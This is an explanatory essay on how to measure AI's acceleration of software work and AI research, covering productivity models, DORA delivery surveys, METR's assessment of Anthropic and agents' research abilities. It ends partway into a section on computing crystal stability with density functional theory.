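Suppose an app is worth three hours of somebody's time, and takes 200 hours to write by hand or one hour with AI. The person wouldn't write it by hand, so AI leaves them two hours better off, even though it appears to save 199. If the app took 2,000 hours to write by hand, the apparent saving would be 1,999 hours and the gain would still be two. Time savings on tasks that people wouldn't do without AI can therefore overstate the gain in value by any amount.

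Substituted work can still be useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic says the work would not have happened without AI. The company clearly benefited, but probably by less than the value of four years of an engineer's time, since it had presumably not thought the fixes were worth that much.

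The same problem affects estimates based on public code. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three language models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which somebody contributed contained more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. This suggests that AI helped a great deal, but Epoch AI treats the estimated hours only as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built it differently. The estimates also varied by model, and for a typical pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

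### Experiments as a second input

Even if researchers get 2.8 times as much done, research may not progress 2.8 times faster, because it also needs experiments, which in AI research run on large numbers of computer chips. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without computing power. Researchers are also needed to come up with experiments worth running.

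Greenblatt models this with another Cobb-Douglas formula:

A = L^0.55 × C^0.45

A is the acceleration of AI research, L is the uplift of the researchers, and C is the factor by which their computing power for experiments grows. If computing power stays the same (C = 1), an uplift of 2.83 gives an acceleration of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. L assumes that every researcher works faster at every task. Hiring 2.83 times as many people would help less.

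The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, and Greenblatt also considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing power, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. With these, the same uplift gives an acceleration of 2.07 or 1.37. AI models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which Greenblatt thinks accounts for about a third of progress. Faster researchers don't speed up that third, so under all these assumptions, eight times as much code would accelerate AI progress as a whole by ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or 1.51.

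However, computing power rarely stays the same. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which by itself would multiply the combined research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. A company that speeds up therefore can't attribute all the change to AI. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to argue that, once the added computing power is counted, AI explains less than half of the acceleration described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

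The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that researchers and computing power can replace each other to some extent. For example, researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing power the companies used per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power good substitutes.

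They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments get more expensive as models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all. With Greenblatt's weights and no additional computing power, an uplift of 2.83 would give an acceleration of 1.9 in the first version and none in the second.

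Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and for lack of better data they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The answer could also affect how much to spend on scientists. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assume an elasticity of 1 between scientists and computing power, but note that if scientists are harder to replace, it might be best to invest more in them.

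### Fields with slower experiments

In other fields, experiments need furnaces, clean rooms and factory trials as well as computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest an exponent of 0.7 for thinking and 0.3 for physical work and equipment in research generally, because about 70% of R&D spending goes on labour. With physical inputs fixed, an uplift of 2.83 would then give an acceleration of 2.07. The exponent for thinking should be lower in fields where experiments cost more. An exponent of 0.3 would give an acceleration of 1.37, and 0.1 would give 1.11. These exponents are assumptions used to show the direction of the effect and are not based on measurements of materials science or quantum computing.

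Shares of spending may also understate the importance of slow experiments. Charging and discharging a battery cell 1,000 times, at four hours per cycle, takes about 24 weeks. The test may cost little, but buying a second testing machine would only let a laboratory test two cells at once. Neither test would finish sooner. For a step like this, Amdahl's law is a better guide than Cobb-Douglas.

AI could still save a lot of time if it reduced the number of experiments. The hypothetical path to a better battery took 500 weeks, made up of five 50-week projects and 250 weeks of factory trials. Doubling the speed of programming shortened it to 490 weeks. If better predictions cut the number of projects from five to three, the path would take 400 weeks, an acceleration of 1.25, although no single experiment would be faster. If the first project succeeded, the path would take 300 weeks, including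 250 weeks of factory trials.

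## Whether software reaches its users sooner

AI has sped up writing code more than any other stage of software development. Before the code reaches users, a team still has to review and test it, merge it into the shared codebase, and deploy it, which means putting the new version on the computers that serve users.

### From written code to release

AI's most visible effect is an increase in the number of code changes. Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and changed how it tests software, monitors it and reverses bad releases. Changes can also get larger, as they did in METR's 2025 trial.

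If AI helps developers submit changes faster than reviewers and testers can finish them, the queue grows and users wait longer for each change. In a steady process, the average time a change takes equals the number of unfinished changes divided by the number finished per week, a rule called Little's law. Suppose a team receives and finishes 20 changes a week and has 40 open, so each takes two weeks on average. If AI raises submissions from 20 to 30 a week but reviewers and testers can still finish only 20, there will be 80 open changes after four weeks, and a new one will take four weeks to finish, twice as long as before.

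Companies that sell development tools report similar problems, but they have an interest in doing so, and their customers may not be typical. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams mention pressure on reviews. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests with AI, but no improvement in delivery across the organisation. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on 22 million runs of the testing service CircleCI in August 2026. Tests were passing more often than earlier in the year, but most teams were not delivering any faster, and daily activity on unfinished branches of code had grown by 40% since the first quarter. Better studies still need to check these figures.

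Some changes fail after release despite review and testing. If a team deploys 100 changes a month and 5% fail, it has five failures to repair. If AI doubles the number of changes and the failure rate rises to 6%, the team has 12. InfoQ (2026) describes a sample calculation in which DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, assumed the same two failure rates and estimated that the additional downtime would cost $344,000.

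Researchers know least about maintenance. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that running software costs far more than building it, so extra code can become a burden. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 surveys of people who use AI to write code. Most looked at immediate productivity or single tasks, and only four asked about quality assurance. Studies like these would not show whether AI-written code is harder to maintain.

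### DORA's survey of software teams

For more than a decade, DORA has studied how teams deliver software. Three of its five measures track throughput (how many changes get to users and how fast), and the other two track instability (how often deployments go wrong).

| Measure | Definition | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from committing a change to running it in production | Throughput |
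| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a given period | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time needed to recover from a deployment that fails | Throughput |
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate repair | Instability |
| Rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident | Instability |

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. About 90% used AI at work, and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive. For 44% of respondents, a committed change took more than a week to reach production, so saving an hour on writing the code would get it to users only slightly sooner.

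DORA's 2025 survey scored each person's AI adoption by how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. Among people with similar characteristics and working environments, those with higher adoption reported higher throughput but also higher instability. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in adoption was also associated with higher instability, by 7.2%, but with 1.5% lower throughput.

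Higher adoption was also associated with better ratings of code quality, which seems to conflict with the finding of more failures. This may be because respondents judge the code in front of them, and many failures only appear when a change is combined with the rest of the system.

DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm to products or to employees' well-being where AI adoption was high. It checked this because some people argue that instability matters less if AI also helps teams fix problems quickly. But faster delivery doesn't have to bring more failures. The survey sorted respondents into seven types of team, and the two types that did well on both speed and stability made up about 40% of the sample.

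The survey can't show that AI caused any of these differences. Respondents reported their own teams' performance, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may differ from others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Causation could also run the other way, because the adoption score includes trust in AI output, and people who have had good results with AI will score higher. Lead time starts when a developer commits the code, so it leaves out the hours spent writing it, where AI helps most. 61% of respondents never used AI as an agent, so the results mostly describe code completion and chat. DORA's 2026 report is a framework for estimating financial returns and does not update the survey.

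### Public repositories

Public repositories record when each change is submitted and merged, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* covers 33,228 merged pull requests in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. vLLM merged an average of 38 pull requests a month from February to September 2023 and 797 a month from January 2025 to June 2026, 21 times as many. SGLang went from 42 a month in early 2024 to 743.

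Much of this growth probably came from more people contributing. In the most recent period, an average of 274 people a month contributed to vLLM and 186 to SGLang, and both numbers had been rising by 10 or 11 a month. Each contributor averaged about three merged changes a month in vLLM and four in SGLang, which people could manage without AI. The changes did not get noticeably larger, and a typical one still added only about 20 lines.

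Individual changes were not merged faster either. Since January 2025, the median time from submission to merge has been 1.04 days in vLLM and 0.62 days in SGLang. Over each project's whole history it was 0.85 and 0.37 days, so earlier changes must have been merged faster. The slowest tenth of changes now take more than two weeks in both projects. In vLLM, the number of comments per change also rose from 0.87 to 3.63, with bots accounting for an estimated 15% to 20% of the increase. Reviewers may have found more to question in AI-written code, but about 40% of each month's contributors were new to the project, and newcomers' changes may need more discussion.

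The study has no comparison group, and its data don't show which code AI wrote. Bot accounts submitted fewer than 0.2% of the merged changes, but an agent's code counts as human if a developer submits it under their own name. The times also leave out changes that were never merged and any wait between the merge and the next release.

Epoch AI's estimates of the effort behind changes to OpenAI's Codex rose unevenly. The share of days with changes that would have taken more than 24 hours of work without AI fell from 2% to 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025, jumped from 1.0% to 5.1% in early 2026, and later reached 8%. The initial 2% was only two days out of 101. Even in the latest quarter, three-quarters of the days had less than 12 hours' worth of work.

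Epoch AI told the language models that made these estimates to ignore time spent on reviews, meetings and waiting for tests. The results therefore indicate that the engineers wrote more, but do not show whether Codex users got improvements sooner.

### Inside two banks

*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,989 survey responses about GitHub Copilot from developers at the American bank BNY. About 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied despite saving half an hour at most, and more than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied despite saving over two hours.

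The survey could not detect very large savings, because the highest answer option was "2+ hours per week". It also covered only one tool. In 11 interviews, developers mentioned effects that hours saved do not measure, such as how easily colleagues can review the code and whether developers still build expertise and feel responsible for the result. Developers who do not understand code they submitted last year may well take longer to repair it.

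Other surveys give very different figures. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that 26% of developers surveyed by the software company Atlassian said they saved ten or more hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier. The drop is surprising because AI tools improved over that year. Developers may be spending more time correcting AI output or may have forgotten how long the work used to take.

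A project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco shows that labour, calendar time and waiting time can change by different amounts. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer with four AI agents added five features to a digital signature platform in August and September 2025. The engineer took nine weeks to do work that the bank had planned for four people over 18 weeks.

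| | Plan or first period | Result | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour (people × three-week periods) | 24 | 3 | 8 times less |
| Calendar time | 18 weeks | 9 weeks | 2 times less |
| Average lead time | 15 days | 18 days in the last period | no improvement |

Lead time stayed between 15 and 20 days even though the engineer's measured output per hour rose 5.4-fold between the first and third periods. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute this to approval windows, accessibility checks by a specialist and handovers to other teams, none of which depend on coding speed. The project still finished early because several pieces of work could go through these steps at the same time.

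This is a single case, and the engineer was also one of the researchers. The savings are measured against a plan for a team of four, which might not have kept to it. Part of the 5.4-fold rise came from a shift towards work on the user interface, which the bank's scoring system rates more highly. The labour figure omits the people who approved the work. All 113 integration tests passed, but the same agents wrote the code and the tests, so both could contain the same misunderstanding. The engineer had worked with the bank's systems for four years and could catch mistakes that a newcomer would have missed.

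### Projects that a machine can check

Some of the most striking examples of shortened projects come from mathematics. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

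*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar project on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. By comparison, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a formal proof of the odd order theorem, one early step in the classification of finite simple groups, in 2012 after six years of work with much less mature tools.

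Mathematicians had already proved both theorems. The agents had to rewrite the proofs in a formal language and fill in every step the mathematicians had skipped, which resembles building a very large program to an exact specification. A proof checker then tests whether each step follows from the previous ones. If it accepts the proof, people don't have to read the thousands of pages of steps, and only need to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should and that the proof does not rely on unproved assumptions.

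This removes the queue for human review. The checker quickly rejects a wrong step, so the agent loses some computing time and tries again, and no later work builds on the mistake. Agents can also build on each other's results as soon as the checker accepts them, so dozens can work in parallel without a person approving each result.

Most software has no such checker, because nobody has written down exactly what it should do. Even a simple specification can be incomplete. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A specification for a bank's website would have to cover the behaviour of every connected system and things like whether customers understand the page. At Itaú, undocumented agreements between old systems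 were the most common cause of rework.

Ordinary tests are a weaker substitute, because they try only some of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. Tests also miss much of what reviewers care about, as METR found when it asked project maintainers to judge AI-written changes. Engineers have formally proved some programs correct, including small operating-system kernels, and AI should reduce the work involved, although somebody still has to decide what to prove.

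### Slow adaptation or a lasting limit

One possible explanation is that organisations have yet to adapt. DORA expects most to go through a temporary dip while people learn the tools and check the output, and while testing and approval expand to handle more changes. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see throughput improve before instability falls. A pilot at Adidas fits this view. Teams that could release software independently and got quick feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while teams tied to the company's central planning system gained little or nothing.

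If this reading is right, teams that keep using AI should have less instability and shorter lead times over the next few years. Those that rebuild their testing and release systems should gain the most. Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC* predicts that the bottleneck will then move to deciding what to build, though the company sells tools for that transition.

Alternatively, review and judgement may be lasting limits. Someone has to decide whether a change is wanted, whether it fits a system that nobody has fully described, and whether to accept responsibility if it fails. Writing code faster does not speed up these decisions. If these limits last, better models would mostly add to the number of unfinished changes, and releases would increase only as fast as the capacity to review changes. Failures would remain more common even in well-run teams that use AI heavily. Projects would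 shrink from years to weeks mainly where a machine can check the result.

The data so far are not enough to choose between the two readings. The change in throughput between DORA's 2024 and 2025 surveys fits the first, but better models could have caused it even if organisations had not adapted. Two surveys are also too few to tell whether the rise in instability will last.

Each reading may be right about different stages. The delay from Itaú's approval windows is a matter of adaptation, because its managers could open them more often whenever they chose. Working out what an undocumented system is supposed to do is harder to speed up, because it takes someone who knows the system. AI reviewers could ease this limit too, if they become so good at catching mistakes that people need to read only a fraction of the changes.

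A better test would follow the same teams for several years and record how many hours people spend reviewing each released change and how often releases fail. If organisations are adapting, review time per change should fall without more releases failing. If human judgement is a lasting limit, teams that cut review time should have more failed releases.

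## AI research as a test case

AI research is one of the few fields that keep good enough records to show how much their pace changed when people began to use AI. The companies that do this research get the newest models before anyone else, and they log their code, experiments and computing power. In 2026 some companies began to publish parts of these records or show them to outsiders.

### Why AI research is a favourable case

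An experiment in AI research is a computer program. A researcher changes how a model learns, trains a small version of it, and compares its score with an unchanged version's. An AI agent can do all of this without any physical work and may have the score within hours. In a battery laboratory, somebody has to mix the powders, and the charging tests can take months.

Quick scores also let an agent try again many times. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster, and scoring an attempt takes little more than a timer and a check that the code still works. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The gain on Anthropic's real training runs is probably much smaller, because its engineers have already optimised the code for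 those runs.

Some AI experiments are slow and expensive. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and companies can afford to train only a few models at the largest scale. But they can move chips from one experiment to another far more easily than a materials laboratory can get another furnace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of this kind is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*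 (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR included models that Anthropic had never released, and could date them by when most of the company's employees got access. It then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If the rate went from 10 to 19 points a year, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9.

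That was METR's main estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It means Anthropic made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The estimate also depends on how the index converts benchmark results into points, since ten points at the top of the scale may not represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

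| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The estimate of 1.7 comes from one of Anthropic's model reports. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with Mythos Preview, after which progress continued at its old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change in that rate more likely.

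METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make it misleading to mix its models with theirs. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

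All these estimates cover what METR calls "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was unsure whether the acceleration extends to messier work. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative, because the best models now solve most of their tasks.

METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Most members of METR's team, but not all, agreed on a factor of about two.

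Anthropic's own estimates were similar. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report of August 2026 described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. A private version gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. The public statement was technically consistent with that indicator, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

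### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, it would have been about 1.2 without AI. METR confidently ruled out that the acceleration came from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to produce the finished models. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. Much of its reasoning is redacted, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

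The interviews suggest one way AI helped. One researcher said that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, but that with AI they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

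Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out only training compute. If AI gives researchers twice as many ideas worth testing, Anthropic has a strong incentive to double the computing power for experiments too. In Greenblatt's formula, where labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, doubling both makes progress twice as fast. Doubling labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone 1.37 times. Dividing the joint effect in proportion to the exponents attributes 55% of it to AI and 45% to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with the remaining 20% due to other factors.

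The weakest assumption here is that Anthropic can get more research compute at a constant cost. It has to buy more chips or take them from training and serving customers. If each doubling of research compute made additional compute about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would expand it less, and AI's share of the joint effect would rise to 80%. AI's share would also be higher if Anthropic had been slow to move its chips. But that would mean Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe about a company that watches its computing power so closely.

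METR said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months. This doesn't refute Tadepalli, because the chips Anthropic keeps adding may be what prevents a bottleneck.

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic expanded its research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra productivity nor the extra compute. In that case, AI could have caused nearly all the acceleration, even with Tadepalli's numbers. But if a regulator had capped research compute, AI alone would have produced only part of the acceleration. That smaller share is the relevant one for Tadepalli's policy conclusion that limits on research compute would slow AI progress more than METR's figure suggests.

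Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes AI to be the main cause and estimates how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Training compute did not grow any faster, so for overall progress to double, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to 3 times. If labour and research compute matter equally and research compute also grows no faster than before, researchers must have become 4 to 9 times as fast, which is the square of the speedup in algorithms. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about 10 times. That is close to the 12 from the staff polls, though the polls are too informal to confirm it.

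Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to living through ten days for every day outside. But the figure depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If Anthropic had expanded research compute in proportion to the uplift, an uplift of 2 to 3 would have been enough at the start. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, based on the amount of code, falls in that range, but it describes the second quarter of 2026, when the models were weaker.

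The answer also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

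A different explanation is that Anthropic had caught up with a change in training. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models then, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so the same kind of training could have caused the faster rise after a delay.

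This would also help explain why METR found a smaller acceleration when it included all developers' models, since OpenAI had already sped up during the period METR used for comparison. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's researchers say they try many more ideas, but they could be right about that even if most of the rise in scores came from better training methods.

### What data would decide

Testing Tadepalli's objection would require knowing how much compute Anthropic used for experiments in each quarter since early 2024, separately from training and from serving customers. Total spending is too broad a measure. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But steady growth, even at this rate, would help sustain a steady pace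 of progress. Research compute could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before.

Anthropic may publish some of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. It gives a snapshot of these measures at Anthropic and says the company plans to let outside evaluators check them. A single snapshot can't show whether growth has changed, so earlier figures would be needed too. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between work on capabilities and work on safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

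A company could measure the effect of AI more directly by giving similar research teams the same chips but different models and comparing their results after a few months. METR did something similar with a single task in its fixed-task pilot. This experiment would show how much a better model helps when compute is fixed, but not how much AI helps compared with working without it.

Future scores will also help distinguish the explanations. If AI is now the main cause and keeps getting better at research, progress should continue to accelerate. If the cause was a one-off change in Anthropic's training methods, the company's scores should keep rising at the new rate without accelerating much further. But a steady rate would not rule out AI as the cause, because ideas also become harder to find.

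Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research it completes per unit of compute may be more useful for forecasting than the statistics companies report. Expanding the range of tasks a model can do does not add computing power to run them, so it may not be enough for runaway progress.

### Agents as researchers

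METR's assessment is mainly about AI helping people. METR says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". OpenAI says it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

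Agents are still weaker at tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of 20 November, reports on tests in which people and models attempted the same tasks, each rated by how long people took. METR added some tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, and some that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America, models continued to improve exponentially on tasks with a checkable answer. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

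A likely reason is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It is harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

Even technical work in a company can be harder than a benchmark. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with benchmark trends. Extrapolating those trends suggested that the best models of early September would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. On real tasks at OpenAI,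 the task length for 80% success was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter, and at Google it was about 9 minutes.

These results may overstate the gaps. Some real assignments may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate at every length, and an 80% standard is strict. Naam's comparison also uses little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Still, the results make it risky to infer from a benchmark alone that an agent can take over a researcher's job.

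AI's judgement is improving too, at least where someone can score it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that, in a comparison by Favaro and Clark, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models choose experiments compared with human experts. It expresses this skill as a compute multiplier, roughly the factor by which good choices increase what a given amount of computing power can achieve, and finds that the multiplier has been growing.

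However, the tasks in *TasteVal* run on a single chip and give quick scores with little noise. Frontier research uses far more chips, and many experiments run at once. So the study has to assume that models improve as fast at choosing large experiments as at choosing small ones. An agent that chooses well when results arrive in minutes may choose less well when each mistake wastes a week.

### What carries over to laboratory science

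Scientists in other fields also write simulations, analyse data and control instruments with software, and agents should help them much as they help AI researchers. As in AI research, agents will probably be better at checkable tasks than at judgement. An agent may calculate the properties of a thousand crystals faster than any chemist, but somebody still has to decide which property matters and whether a surprising measurement is a discovery or the result of a faulty instrument.

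The dispute over attribution would arise in laboratories too. If a laboratory buys robots and starts using AI in the same year, its records won't show how much each contributed. Researchers who work faster also want to run more experiments. Anthropic could respond by adding chips, but a materials laboratory would need more furnaces, testing machines and trained staff, which take longer to get.

Experiments in AI research are much faster than most physical ones, so the two-fold acceleration at Anthropic is a poor forecast for other fields. If researchers got a 10-fold uplift, as Cotra guesses, and everything else stayed the same, research on algorithms would go 3.5 times as fast, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.1, chosen only as illustrations, research would go 2.0 and 1.26 times as fast.

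Physical experiments also give less reliable scores. Two runs of the same program on the same data should give nearly the same result, while two samples from the same furnace may differ because of an impurity or a slightly different temperature, so an agent needs repeated measurements to tell whether a change helped. Parts of quantum computing are closer to AI research in this respect, because researchers can test algorithms and small circuits in simulation before anyone builds a device.

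AI research also has a feedback loop that other fields mostly lack. A better model can help researchers build the next one, so an acceleration may compound. Materials scientists will benefit indirectly when they get better models, but their own discoveries, such as a better battery, will seldom speed up their later experiments.

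## Predicting new materials by computer

In AI research, testing an idea often takes only hours. Materials scientists can also get quick answers at the first stage of a project, because a computer can estimate whether a crystal would be stable before anyone makes it. With AI, these estimates take so little computing that researchers now screen millions of crystals at a time. They disagree about how many of the predictions are correct, new and useful.

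### How a calculation judges a crystal

Researchers usually calculate a crystal's energy and other properties with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method based on quantum mechanics. An exact calculation would have to account for how every electron affects every other, which is impossible in practice for all but very small systems. DFT instead uses the electron density, which is how much negative charge there is at each point in space. In principle the density determines the energy, but nobody knows the exact formula, so researchers use approximations. A DFT program starts with a guess at the density, calculates how electrons would behave in the resulting electric field, and uses that to get a new density, repeating these steps until the density stops changing. Then it moves the atoms slightly in the direction of the forces on them and repeats the whole calculation until the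 atoms settle.

A compound with a low energy can still be unstable, because the same atoms might have an even lower energy as a mixture of other substances. Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB, and somebody proposes a new one, A₃B. The energies in this example are invented and are given in electronvolts (eV) per atom, relative to the pure elements.

| Substance | Share of B atoms | Energy per atom |
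|---|---|---|
| Pure A | 0 | 0 |
| A₃B (candidate) | 1/4 | −0.17 eV |
| AB | 1/2 | −0.40 eV |
| Pure B | 1 | 0 |

Four atoms of A₃B have an energy of 4 × −0.17 = −0.68 eV. The same atoms would have an energy of 2 × −0.40 = −0.80 eV as two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB. The candidate could therefore release 0.12 eV, or 0.03 eV per atom, by breaking down. On a graph of energy per atom against composition, the lines joining the stable substances form the convex hull, and the candidate lies 0.03 eV above it. A crystal on the hull is called a predicted-stable material, whether or not anyone has made it, because according to the calculation it will not break down into other compounds.

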